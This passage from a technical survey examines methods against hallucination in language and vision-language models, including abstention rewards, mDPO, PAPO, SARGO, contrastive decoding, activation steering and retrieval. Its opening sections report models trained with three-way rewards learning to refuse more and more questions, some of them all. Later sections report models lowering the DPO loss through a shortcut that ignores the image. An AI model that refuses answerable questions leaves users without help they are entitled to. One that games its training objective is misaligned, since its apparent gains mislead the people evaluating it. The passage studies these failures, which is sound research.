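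Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the three-way reward often led models to decline more and more questions, sometimes all of them. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a hard question: six wrong answers, which score −1, and two refusals, which score 0. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7. If refusals scored −0.9 instead of 0, their advantage would be the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Early in training, groups like this outnumber the other groups that affect refusals, so the model learns to decline before it learns to answer. Once it declines everything, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

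KARL makes the reward for declining depend on the group of answers sampled for each question. A refusal scores −1 if at least one answer in the group is correct and +1 if none is. Early in training, KARL also uses a plain right-or-wrong reward on some questions so that the model learns to answer before it learns to decline. On questions from Google searches, Llama 3.1 8B trained with KARL answered 42.7% correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% for the fixed three-way reward. KARL therefore adds 7.8 points of correct answers and 5.2 points of wrong ones, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. With the right-or-wrong reward, the model answered 56.3% correctly, so training it to decline still reduced its correct answers.

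*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the reward for declining to answer according to the sampled answers. This method beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a model may not recover from excessive caution. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and declining scores 0. An answer with probability q of being correct then scores q − λ(1 − q) on average, so answering is worthwhile only if q is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 82% when λ is 4.5. Training doesn't reliably find this threshold. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should counteract excessive caution. But if the model answers with probability p, the effects of both the reward and this penalty on whether it answers are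 proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so both effects nearly vanish as the model stops answering.

Their proof applies under certain conditions, one of which is that answering every question would lose points on average. In one experiment, within ten training steps, a small language model stopped answering questions it could still solve. They propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and using a separate rule to withhold low-confidence answers when people use the model.

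### How a model can learn a preference without the image

DPO for vision-language models uses the same loss as for text-only models, except that the prompt x contains an image as well as a question. The loss does not require the model to use both.

Suppose a photo shows the Rio–Antirrio Bridge over empty water, and the user asks what is on the water. The preferred answer is "Nothing" and the rejected one is "A ferry". If the rejected answers in the training data usually add an object and the preferred ones usually don't, a model can learn to avoid extra objects without learning to check the photo for them. The table compares an invented model that learns only to avoid extra objects with one that learns to use the photo. In the table, β is 1 and a damaged photo is one with most of the scene missing.

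| | Before training | After, ignoring the photo | After, using the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Nothing", intact photo | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of "A ferry", intact photo | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of "Nothing", damaged photo | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Image-comparison loss (explained below) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected answer in both models. The loss is −log σ(log 2 − log ½) = −log 0.8, or 0.22, for each. DPO only compares two answers to the same photo, so it cannot distinguish these models. A user would notice the difference on a photo that does show a ferry, because the model that ignores the photo would still tend to answer "Nothing".

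Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found evidence of this shortcut. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed. The version trained without images did as well as, or slightly better than, the normal one on a hallucination test that includes images. Most of what the model learned from DPO evidently didn't depend on the images.

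Their remedy, mDPO, adds a loss that keeps the answer the same and changes the image. With q for the question, m for the intact image and m′ for a damaged copy, it is:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | m, q) / π₀(y⁺ | m, q) ) − log( π(y⁺ | m′, q) / π₀(y⁺ | m′, q) ) ] )

This loss falls when training makes the preferred answer more likely with the intact image than with the damaged one. In the example, a model that ignores the photo doubles the probability in both cases, so the difference is zero and the loss stays at 0.69.

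mDPO also fixes a weakness that has nothing to do with images. DPO rewards only a relative gain, so both answers can become less likely. If "Nothing" fell from 20% to 10% and "A ferry" from 40% to 5%, the DPO loss would again be 0.22. An additional term, called an anchor, penalises the model when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was before training.

Fei Wang and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time. The table shows the results for Bunny, with β at 0.1.

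| Training | Answers with a hallucination | Descriptions that name an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three (mDPO) | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison helped more than the anchor, and the two worked best together. The choice of damaged image also mattered. With a random crop of less than 20% of the original, 27.0% of descriptions named an absent object, compared with 33.7% for crops of 20% to 50% and 40.7% for an unrelated photo. An unrelated photo is so easy to recognise as wrong that the model learns little about details. However, a crop may contain everything the answer mentions, in which case the loss makes a correct answer less likely.

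The largest gain was on questions that make a false assumption about the image. Bunny scored 1.50 out of 6 on these after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO, although the test has only about a dozen such questions.

### Can a text model ignore its document?

A text-only model that answers from a supplied document could take the same shortcut. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of summaries of the same document, with that document in the prompt, just as the image version compares two answers about the same photo. If the preferred summaries tend to be short or contain few numbers, a model can lower the loss by writing such summaries whatever the document contains.

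Fei Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO may neglect part of the input in other tasks too, but they tested only images. A direct test would be to repeat their control on text, training on the summary pairs with the documents removed. The loss allows a model to ignore part of the input in either case. One guess is that this happens less often with text, because a language model has learned from pretraining to use earlier words to predict later ones, whereas visual tokens are new to it.

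The remedy should be easier to apply to documents than to photos. If one sentence in a document says that a bridge opened in 2004, a developer can delete it and train the model to make "2004" more likely with the sentence than without it. Removing one fact from a photo requires careful editing, and a random crop removes only the facts that happen to fall outside it.

### What a label costs

All of these methods need a way to decide which answer is better. For text, people or programs can look facts up. Tian and colleagues cite a report that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one biography, and that checking 505 cost about $2,000. At those rates, checking the 2,960 biographies in their training set would take 444 hours and cost nearly $12,000. They avoided this cost by using a program to compare the claims with Wikipedia, where one article can be used to check every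 biography of the same person.

Checking a description of a photo requires a person or a model to examine the photo. In RLHF-V, a 2024 method by Tianyu Yu and colleagues, people corrected the wrong segments of a model's descriptions, and the model was trained to prefer each corrected description to the original. If a person changes only "three towers" to "four towers", the words before the change have the same probabilities in both descriptions, so they cancel out in the DPO loss. The training signal therefore comes from the number and what follows it. In a comparison by Fei Wang and colleagues using a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, RLHF-V reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 46.3% to 12.2%.

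Another vision-language model can do the checking more cheaply, but it may misread the same photo. Relying on the consistency of a model's own answers, as Tian and colleagues did for text, is also risky with images, because the language prior can produce the same mistake every time.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, avoid the need to find errors by adding them deliberately. Their method, APASI, works as follows:

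1. The model describes many images, and a program records which objects it tends to mention together.
2. The program picks a sentence from one description, usually near the end, where hallucinations are more common.
3. It chooses an object that often accompanies the others but does not appear in the description, such as a fork in a description of plates.
4. The model writes a sentence about that object without receiving the image, and this sentence replaces the original one.

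In each pair, the original description is the preferred answer and the altered one is the rejected answer. The original may contain errors too, but the altered version probably contains more. One round of training took about 520 minutes on eight GPUs. Creating the pairs took less than a third of that time and required no annotators. Training on about 23,000 pairs reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image from 51.0% to 38.1%, and training on 130,000 pairs reduced it to 23.2%.

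Results on yes-or-no questions are less consistent. With the larger training set, F1 rose from 74.7 to 86.7 on one test but fell slightly on POPE, from 85.9 to 85.0. The pairs may also allow the shortcut that mDPO was designed to prevent. Each added sentence starts from a template such as "A fork appears", so a model could learn to avoid that wording without using the image. Training on the same pairs with the images removed would show how much of the improvement comes from this shortcut.

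### Rewarding dependence on the image

A training method can also reward a model for using the image at all. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 mistakes by a vision-language model trained on maths and logic problems with a reward that depended on whether its answer was right. In 67% of them, the model had misread the image.

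Their method, PAPO, keeps the reward for correct answers and adds a bonus. It hides a random 60% of the image's patches and compares the probability of the same answer o with the intact image I and with the masked one:

r = π(o | q, I) / π(o | q, I masked)

bonus = γ × (r − log r − 1)

The bonus is zero when r is 1, which means the mask makes no difference, and increases as r moves away from 1. If the answer is four times as likely with the intact image as with the masked one, the expression in brackets is 1.6. The bonus requires no labels, but it rewards any dependence on the image. A model that miscounted the towers differently with each version of the photo could also earn it, so the reward for correct answers remains essential.

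In four of five comparisons across different models and training methods, PAPO raised average accuracy by 4.4% to 5.5% relative to the same training without the bonus. The fifth gain was 17.5%, but only because the model trained without PAPO had broken down. In the other four comparisons, the gains on benchmarks that depend most on the image were 5.6% to 8.0%. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a counting test rose from 74% to 90%. In a manual check, mistakes in reading the image fell by 30.5%.

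Too large a bonus makes the model less accurate. With γ at 0.02, a 3-billion-parameter model improved, but at 0.04 its average accuracy fell from 48% to 34%. A larger model broke down even at 0.02 and began inserting unrelated words into its reasoning, unless the researchers added terms to discourage erratic predictions. Hiding the whole image made a breakdown more likely and gave smaller gains than hiding 60% of it. The researchers think a blank image teaches the model to attend to pictures regardless of what they contain. Similarly, mDPO did poorly with unrelated photos.

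Developers can also encourage a model to use the image by changing the prompt's word vectors, without adding a new reward. *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings* (Agrawal, KV and colleagues, 2025) averages the image's visual tokens and blends the result into the vector for every word of the prompt. Training then proceeds as usual, but the language model no longer receives any of these words as the vector it learned from text alone. This improved results by 9.33% on MMVP, the test built from pairs of images that CLIP confuses.

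Neither approach can restore details that the encoder has lost. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared architectures in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* and found that stronger encoders and higher resolution reduced confusion between similar-looking objects. Better alignment between image and text mainly reduced guesses about things that could not be determined from the image, such as the name of a car's owner. If resizing has erased a tower, rewarding the answer "four" may teach the model to state things it cannot see, much as training on unfamiliar facts did in the FLAME experiment.

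### Keeping the detail

Training against hallucination often makes image descriptions less complete. After mDPO training, Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the objects in a set of test images, down from 75.6%. LLaVA-1.5 7B showed no such loss. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested mDPO on newer models and found that coverage fell for both versions of Qwen3-VL.

SARGO uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on both a description's accuracy and what it leaves out. Suppose a photo has eight labelled objects and the model named six before training. If it now names only three, all correctly, it has lost half its earlier coverage, so SARGO halves the credit for accuracy. Further terms reward newly found objects and penalise very short or repetitive answers. The table shows how Qwen3-VL 4B performed on the same test images as before when the researchers removed parts of the reward.

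| Training | Mentioned objects that are absent | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 74.2% |
| mDPO | 6.4% | 68.8% |
| SARGO | 3.9% | 76.2% |
| SARGO without the coverage reward | 4.1% | 62.3% |
| SARGO without the penalty for short or repetitive answers | 1.7% | 58.0% |

The last version has by far the lowest error rate, but it achieves this with extremely short answers that leave out much of the image.

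SARGO also changes how the model learns from a flawed answer. If a description correctly mentions four towers but then mentions a ferry that isn't in the photo, ordinary reinforcement learning may lower the probability of every word in the description, including "four towers". SARGO measures which words become more likely when the model is given the photo's object labels and human-written captions. It penalizes those words less in bad answers and boosts them more in good ones. With the same reward but without this adjustment, 7.2% of the mentioned objects were absent from the photo and coverage was 71.5%.

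The reward is similar to the test, since both compare the objects in a description with a list of labels. However, in a separate evaluation with GPT-4, the share of sentences with a hallucination also fell, from 34.5% to 13.7%. SARGO still needs photos that people have labelled, and this experiment used 10,000. Like CHAIR, its reward checks only which kinds of object a description names, not how many there are.

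## Changing word choice and internal activations

Decoding methods and activation editing can change a model's answers without retraining it. Both usually require access to the model's internals, so researchers test them mainly on small open models. Both have been tried on text and image tasks, but a method that helps a model recall a fact may be counterproductive when the model must answer from a photo.

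### Comparing two predictions

Contrastive decoding makes two predictions of the next word and compares them. The preferred prediction, p₊, comes from the full model with its full input. The weakened prediction, p₋, comes from a model or an input that lacks something. Huang expresses many of these methods with one formula, which gives each word w a score:

score(w) = a × log p₊(w) − b × log p₋(w)

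The weights a and b depend on the method. A word rises in score relative to other words if it is much less likely in the weakened prediction than in the preferred one.

Sicong Leng and colleagues introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in 2023. It gets the weakened prediction by running the same model on the same question, but with random noise added to the photo. Without visual detail, the model should rely on its language prior, so subtracting this prediction should remove the prior's influence. Usually, a is 2 and b is 1, which makes each word's new probability proportional to p₊² ÷ p₋.

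Suppose a user uploads a photo of the Rio–Antirrio Bridge, with all four towers visible, and asks how many there are. The table lists invented probabilities for three possible next words.

| Next word | Clear photo | Noisy photo | After the contrast | After the contrast, with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 53% | 80% | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| four | 45% | 19.99% | 18.9% | 74.3% |
| white | 2% | 0.01% | 74.6% | 0% |

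With the clear photo alone, greedy decoding writes "two". The contrast makes "four" nearly three times as likely as "two", as intended. But the most likely word is now "white", which fits the photo but doesn't answer the question. The contrast favours "white" because the noise hides the colour of the cables and cuts that word's probability by a factor of 200.

Contrastive methods therefore add a cut-off called the adaptive plausibility constraint. It excludes every word whose probability in the preferred prediction is less than β times that of the most likely word. With β at its usual value of 0.1, the cut-off here is 5.3%, so the method excludes "white" and chooses "four". Although it was meant as a safeguard, the constraint accounts for much of VCD's apparent success.

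### Drawing on memory or subtracting it

The effect of a contrast depends on what the weakened prediction lacks.

| Method | Source of the weakened prediction | What the contrast should favour |
|---|---|---|
| Original contrastive decoding | A smaller model | Whatever the larger model does better |
| Context-aware decoding | The same model without the supplied passage | The passage |
| VCD | The same model with a noisy photo | The photo |
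| Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) | The same model with a misleading instruction | The photo |
| Self-introspective decoding (SID) | The same model with only its least-attended visual tokens | The photo |
| DoLa | An earlier layer of the same model | Whatever the later layers add |

DoLa, a text method, is designed to draw out facts the model has learned. VCD, a vision-language method, is designed to subtract the model's learned biases, but this can also remove useful knowledge. Context-aware decoding is a text method, but like VCD it favours the supplied input over what the model learned in training.

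The same arithmetic applies to a passage as to a photo. If a user pastes in an article that wrongly says the bridge opened in 2003, the article replaces the clear photo in the table, and having no article replaces the noisy photo. The true year, 2004, replaces "two", and 2003 replaces "four". The contrast then raises the probability of 2003 from 45% to 74%, which suits a summary of the article but not a question about the bridge itself.

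DoLa could fail in the opposite way on the tower question. If the later layers add the expectation of two towers, DoLa will strengthen "two". Huang notes that a word may gain probability across the layers either because the model is integrating a fact or because it is growing more confident in a mistake.

### What the text methods achieved

A language model passes its input through layers and normally makes its prediction from the last one. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also makes a prediction from an earlier layer and subtracts it from the last layer's prediction, with both weights set to 1. In the paper's example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability throughout the layers, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later ones. The subtraction therefore favours "Olympia".

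For each word, DoLa chooses the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. When a 32-layer LLaMA model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing until the last few layers. Its predictions for words such as "was", and for words copied from the question, settled by the middle layers. Choosing the earlier layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding.

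Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows results for LLaMA 33B, a 2023 model. The last row is calculated from the others, using the test's rule that "I have no comment" counts as true.

| Result | Ordinary decoding | Contrast with a smaller model | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 62.5% | 81.5% | 56.4% |
| Informative | 69.0% | 45.0% | 92.4% |
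| True and informative | 31.7% | 36.7% | 49.1% |
| "I have no comment" | 38.1% | 62.7% | 8.2% |
| True, of the questions it answered | 39% | 50% | 53% |

DoLa lowered this model's truthfulness score on the test because the model declined fewer questions. Asked about the effects of red shoes, it had replied "I have no comment", but with DoLa it claimed that they make it harder to hide. A larger share of the answers it gave were true, but false answers also rose from 37.5% to 43.6% of all questions. DoLa raised truthfulness by 4 to 12 points in the other three sizes of LLaMA, which had declined fewer questions to begin with.

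DoLa made decoding only 1% to 8% slower. It can't correct a falsehood that the model learned in training. It also didn't improve factuality in a small GPT-2 model, perhaps because facts are less separated by layer in that model.

Inference-time intervention pursues the same goal by changing activations, the numbers that pass through the network. Its developers, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked on attention heads, the small units that gather information from earlier words:

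1. They gave the model questions from TruthfulQA, each paired with a true or false answer, and recorded the output of every head.
2. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, where chance is 50%.
3. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and found the direction from each head's average output for false answers to its average for true ones.
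4. While the model wrote a new answer, they shifted the output x of each selected head along that direction, θ, at every word:

x → x + α × σ × θ

Here σ is the usual spread of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength.

This raised LLaMA 7B's share of true answers from 31.6% to 45.1%. Shifting the heads in a random direction, with the strength tuned the same way, gave 32.3%, so the gain came from the particular direction and not from disturbing the model. The same directions also raised accuracy on three other tests by 1.5 to 4.7 points without adjustment.

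Stronger shifts made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. With Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, truthfulness rose from 56% to 89%, but informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%, judging by the combined score for true and informative answers. On LLaMA 7B, the simpler method of putting example questions in the prompt did better than the intervention. When the researchers allowed each method the same 5% of the questions, prompting gave a combined score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention. Using both gave 51.4%.

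### Why visual contrastive decoding seemed to work

VCD improved scores on POPE, the test that asks whether an object is in a photo. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that these improvements were unrelated to hallucination. They tested LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, and Qwen-VL 7B. The table shows results for the smaller LLaVA model with greedy decoding.

| Questions | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, VCD | "Yes" answers, greedy | "Yes" answers, VCD |
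|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photos, random absent objects | 87.1% | 88.6% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| GQA photos, absent objects that would fit the scene | 80.9% | 78.0% | 54.0% | 63.3% |

In both sets, half the correct answers are "yes". VCD made the model answer "yes" more often, which helped on the set where it had answered "yes" too rarely and hurt on the set where it had answered "yes" too often.

VCD is based on the assumption that a noisy photo makes the model report objects that aren't there, but on the COCO questions noise reduced "yes" answers from 39.2% to 28.2%. The model mostly responded to a degraded photo by answering that objects were absent. Subtracting a prediction that leans toward "no" pushes the final answer toward "yes", whatever the photo shows.

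Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that also favour "yes" but add no information about the image. One appends an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the COCO questions, the second method raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.3 points across the three models, more than VCD's 1.5 to 2.5.

The plausibility constraint caused a separate problem when the model sampled its answers. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would be wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, so the constraint removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding would have done the same without any contrast.

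Adding only the constraint to sampling raised accuracy on the GQA questions by 1.2 to 1.6 points. That was most of VCD's gain in many cases, but VCD still scored 0.1 to 1.2 points higher in all nine comparisons. The constraint therefore doesn't explain all of VCD's gain, and the shift toward "yes" may explain some of the rest.

### Looking for a correction that depends on the error

A genuine correction should push a wrong "yes" toward "no" and leave a correct "yes" alone. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-1.5 7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photos. The model answered "yes" wrongly 257 times and correctly 3,453 times.

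They ranked these answers by how strongly VCD pushed each one toward "no" and calculated the AUC, the chance that a random wrong "yes" ranks above a random right one. If the push has no relation to the error, the AUC is 0.5. VCD scored 0.523, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55. VCD moved 96.5% of the wrong answers further toward "yes".

A poor test could also produce a result near 0.5, so Bendre and colleagues checked theirs with an artificial correction built from a probe that predicts whether the object is in the photo. This correction scored 0.885, so the model's activations held information that could have identified many of the errors, but VCD's correction hardly reflected it. One reason may be that noise leaves much of this information in place. A probe could still detect the object fairly well in noisy photos, so the information appears in both predictions and largely cancels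 out when VCD subtracts one from the other.

In the same study, replacing VCD's correction on each question with its average over all the questions raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding. The average is the same for every photo, so the part of the correction that varied between photos made the results worse.

ICD and SID had higher AUCs (0.639 and 0.691), but neither corrected many errors. ICD's average push was far too small to change a typical answer. SID pushed both right and wrong answers toward "yes", but it pushed the wrong ones less.

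### Captions and random noise

Yes-or-no questions might understate what a contrast does for longer answers, so Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 COCO photos. The table shows CHAIRₛ, here the percentage of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the photo. The first four rows use sampling, and β is 0.1 for all methods that include the constraint.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
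|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint without a contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD already includes the constraint, so the difference between their rows shows the effect of the contrast alone. The contrast made the descriptions worse in every model, by 3.8 to 5.3 points. Greedy decoding did best throughout. Shorter descriptions are unlikely to explain its advantage, because other researchers found that LLaVA-1.5's greedy descriptions were about as long as its sampled ones.

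Bendre and colleagues say the constraint helps because it makes sampling resemble greedy decoding. This explanation fits yes-or-no answers well, but it overstates the effect on descriptions at the usual setting. For LLaVA, the constraint raised vocabulary overlap with greedy answers only from 0.34 to 0.41, where 1 means identical vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that the constraint removes unlikely words, much as top-k and top-p sampling do.

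The researchers also replaced the contrast with random noise of the same average size and spread, again for LLaVA only. For VCD, CHAIRₛ was 51.4 with the noise and 57.2 with the real contrast. For SID, the scores were 51.5 and 51.8. With 500 descriptions, the standard error of each score is about two points, so the noise probably isn't better than leaving the contrast out. But a method that works by finding hallucinated words should clearly beat random noise, and neither VCD nor SID did.

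The evidence against SID is weaker than the evidence against VCD. A word's probability depends on its score relative to other words' scores, so a method can help by raising the scores of real objects more than those of invented ones. Bendre and colleagues expected a good method to lower the scores of invented objects too, but this isn't necessary. Among the ten most likely words at each step, SID raised the scores of real objects more, on average, than those of invented ones in all three models. It was therefore somewhat selective, though not enough to beat greedy decoding.

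These experiments cover models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the analysis of activations covers only one of them. They are strong evidence against VCD on models of this size, but they don't show that every contrastive method must fail. Context-aware decoding may have an advantage, because deleting a passage removes its facts from the input completely, while adding noise to a photo leaves traces of its objects. Its gains still need the same checks. Huang recommends testing it on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer.

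### Giving the image more attention

An attention head gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores to weights that sum to one. Attention reweighting raises the scores of the visual tokens, so the model takes more from the image and less from the text.

It's hard to know which visual tokens to favour. Models give a lot of attention to a few tokens that carry little meaning, known as attention sinks, so a method that boosts whatever already gets the most attention will mostly boost those. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Dynamics Matter*, look for parts of the image that gain attention from one layer to the next. With Aₗ as the attention that a part of the image receives in layer l, they calculate

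P = average over layers of max(0, Aₗ − Aₗ₋₁)

The PADE method adds a scaled version of P to the scores of the visual tokens in one layer. It also lowers the scores of the system tokens, the standing instructions at the start of a prompt, so that the extra attention doesn't come from the user's question.

PADE raised POPE accuracy by about 2 to 3 points across five models on questions about random absent objects. In descriptions of up to 128 tokens, it reduced CHAIRₛ from 55.1 to 48.6 for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 30.2 to 27.8 for the newer LLaVA-NeXT. The table of these results omits the descriptions' actual length and the share of real objects they mention, so readers can't tell how much detail was lost. The same researchers found almost no benefit from VCD, which changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.63% to 84.57%.

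More attention to an image doesn't guarantee a better-grounded answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image's share of attention can rise just because the text's scores fall. If the scores before rescaling total 1 for the visual tokens and 4 for the text tokens, the image gets 20% of the attention. Halving the text's total raises the image's share to 33%, even though the image's scores haven't changed. An attention head can also attend closely to visual tokens whose content has no effect on the next word, or makes the wrong word more likely.

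Causal route gating splits each attention head's output into an image part and a text part, and estimates how much each part raises or lowers the score of the word the model is about to write. Suppose that word is "two" and the photo shows four towers. In some heads, the image part may lower the score of "two" while the text part raises it. The method selects the heads with this conflict that depend most on text, and multiplies their text part by a number between 0 and 0.5. If the image part raises the score and the text part lowers it, the number is between 0.5 and 1. The image part is left unchanged.

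For LLaVA-1.5 7B, this reduced CHAIRₛ from 52.8 to 34.2. The drop did not come just from the model writing less, since the descriptions became slightly longer and the share of real objects mentioned stayed about the same, at 77.8% compared with 77.3%.

The evidence for the result is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Zhe Cheng and colleagues got a CHAIRₛ of 34.7 when they intervened only where text supported the word and the image opposed it, and 35.2 when they intervened only where text opposed the word and the image supported it. The first change removes support for the word and the second removes opposition to it, so they should have opposite effects, yet each gave almost the full benefit. The gain may come from weakening the influence of text in general. Weakening it in the same number of randomly chosen heads would test this.

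### Steering toward the image

Activation steering works like inference-time intervention but can target the image instead of stored facts. A developer finds a direction d that separates activations with a clear image from those with a damaged one. While the model writes, the developer adds a multiple of that direction to the activations h in each layer:

h → h + α × d

VTI, an earlier method of this kind, appeared to reduce hallucinations, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* that it also shortened descriptions. They fed the model the same text with and without VTI and compared the score of the token that ends the answer with that of the highest-scoring alternative. VTI narrowed the gap at each step, making the model more likely to stop early, which by itself lowers the CHAIR hallucination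 score.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to random damage, which changes more than the model's tendency to hallucinate. Their own method, MESA, tries to isolate that tendency:

1. They blur, mask, shuffle or otherwise damage photos and record how the model's predictions change.
2. They train a small network to alter the visual tokens of an intact photo, so that the model's likeliest words resemble those for the damaged photos. A second training goal keeps the less likely words close to their original probabilities.
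3. They record how the alteration changes the activations and extract the main direction of that change.
4. They steer the model in the opposite direction while it writes.

The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 photos, with greedy decoding.

| Method | CHAIRₛ | Real objects mentioned | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7 | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| MESA | 31.0 | 75.8% | 93.5 |
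| MESA, trained only to keep the less likely words unchanged | 41.6 | 75.6% | 93.8 |

MESA's descriptions were longer than VTI's but had far fewer errors, so length explains little of its gain. MESA lost about two points of coverage on LLaVA but none on Qwen-VL, where CHAIRₛ fell from 38.7 to 29.0.

The version in the last row had no training goal related to hallucination, yet it still reduced CHAIRₛ by seven points, about 40% of the full effect. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model in ways that have little to do with the image. Kenneth Li and colleagues used a random direction to rule out this explanation for their text method, and the same control would help here.

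### Baselines a new method must beat

An unusually weak baseline can inflate a method's reported gain. For greedy decoding on the three COCO question sets in POPE, Yin and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.5% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5 averages 81.4% in the tables for MESA and causal route gating. Against the higher baseline, MESA's reported gain would shrink from 5.6 points to about 1.5, and route gating's from 6.3 to about 2.2. This comparison is rough because the prompts may differ and the route-gating table doesn't list the source of its photos.

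Those two tables also contain identical accuracy and F1 scores for VCD on LLaVA-1.5, to two decimal places, on all three question sets, so at least one team probably copied the scores instead of running VCD again. Zhang and colleagues also used greedy decoding for every method except the contrastive ones, so their comparison with VCD does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of sampling.

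A developer who claims that a new method reduces hallucination should compare it with the following baselines, using the same model, prompts and images:

- **Greedy decoding.** Beating random sampling isn't enough, because greedy decoding often does that at no extra cost.
- **The plausibility constraint alone.** If a method includes a cut-off, this shows whether the contrast adds anything.
- **A constant shift toward "yes" or "no".** The developer should choose the constant on separate questions, and the new method should beat it on sets where the model initially leans toward "yes" as well as those where it leans toward "no".
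- **A random change of the same size.** This could be noise in place of a contrast, a random direction in place of a steering vector, or randomly chosen heads in place of selected ones.
- **Ordinary descriptions cut to the same length.** The developer should also report the share of real objects mentioned.
- **Ordinary decoding with the same number of refusals.** This matters most for text, where DoLa and the original contrastive decoding changed how often the model declined to answer.
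- **Another use of the same computing time.** VCD and causal route gating roughly double the time needed for each word, which could instead pay for a second look at an enlarged part of the photo.

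## Adding evidence and checking the draft

If a model never learned when a bridge opened, no decoding method can supply the date, but a web search can. The number of towers visible in a user's photo has to come from the photo itself, so a system that needs more evidence has to examine the photo again, for example by enlarging part of it.

### Searching for a fact

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents to answer from. Software turns the user's question into a query, searches a collection or the web, and adds the best passages to the prompt. The answer depends on what the system searches for, which sources it relies on and which passages the model uses. Huang points out that a failure in any of these can produce the same wrong answer. Questions that take several steps are especially prone to error. To find out how old a bridge's architect was when it opened, a system must first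 find the architect. If it gets the name wrong, every later search leads toward a coherent answer about the wrong person.

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) measured how much search helped an early GPT-4. Their method, FreshPrompt, sent each question to Google and listed the results in the prompt with their sources and dates, placing the newest last, closest to the question. On 500 questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 75.6%. An answer counted as correct only if every claim in it was accurate and current. Accuracy rose from 12.0% to 59.2% on facts that change within a year, and from 58.2% to 88.7% on facts from before 2022.

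Search may not account for the whole gain, because FreshPrompt also gave the model five worked examples that plain GPT-4 didn't get. But the amount of evidence clearly mattered. With the same examples, accuracy was 61.4% with one search result and 77.6% with fifteen.

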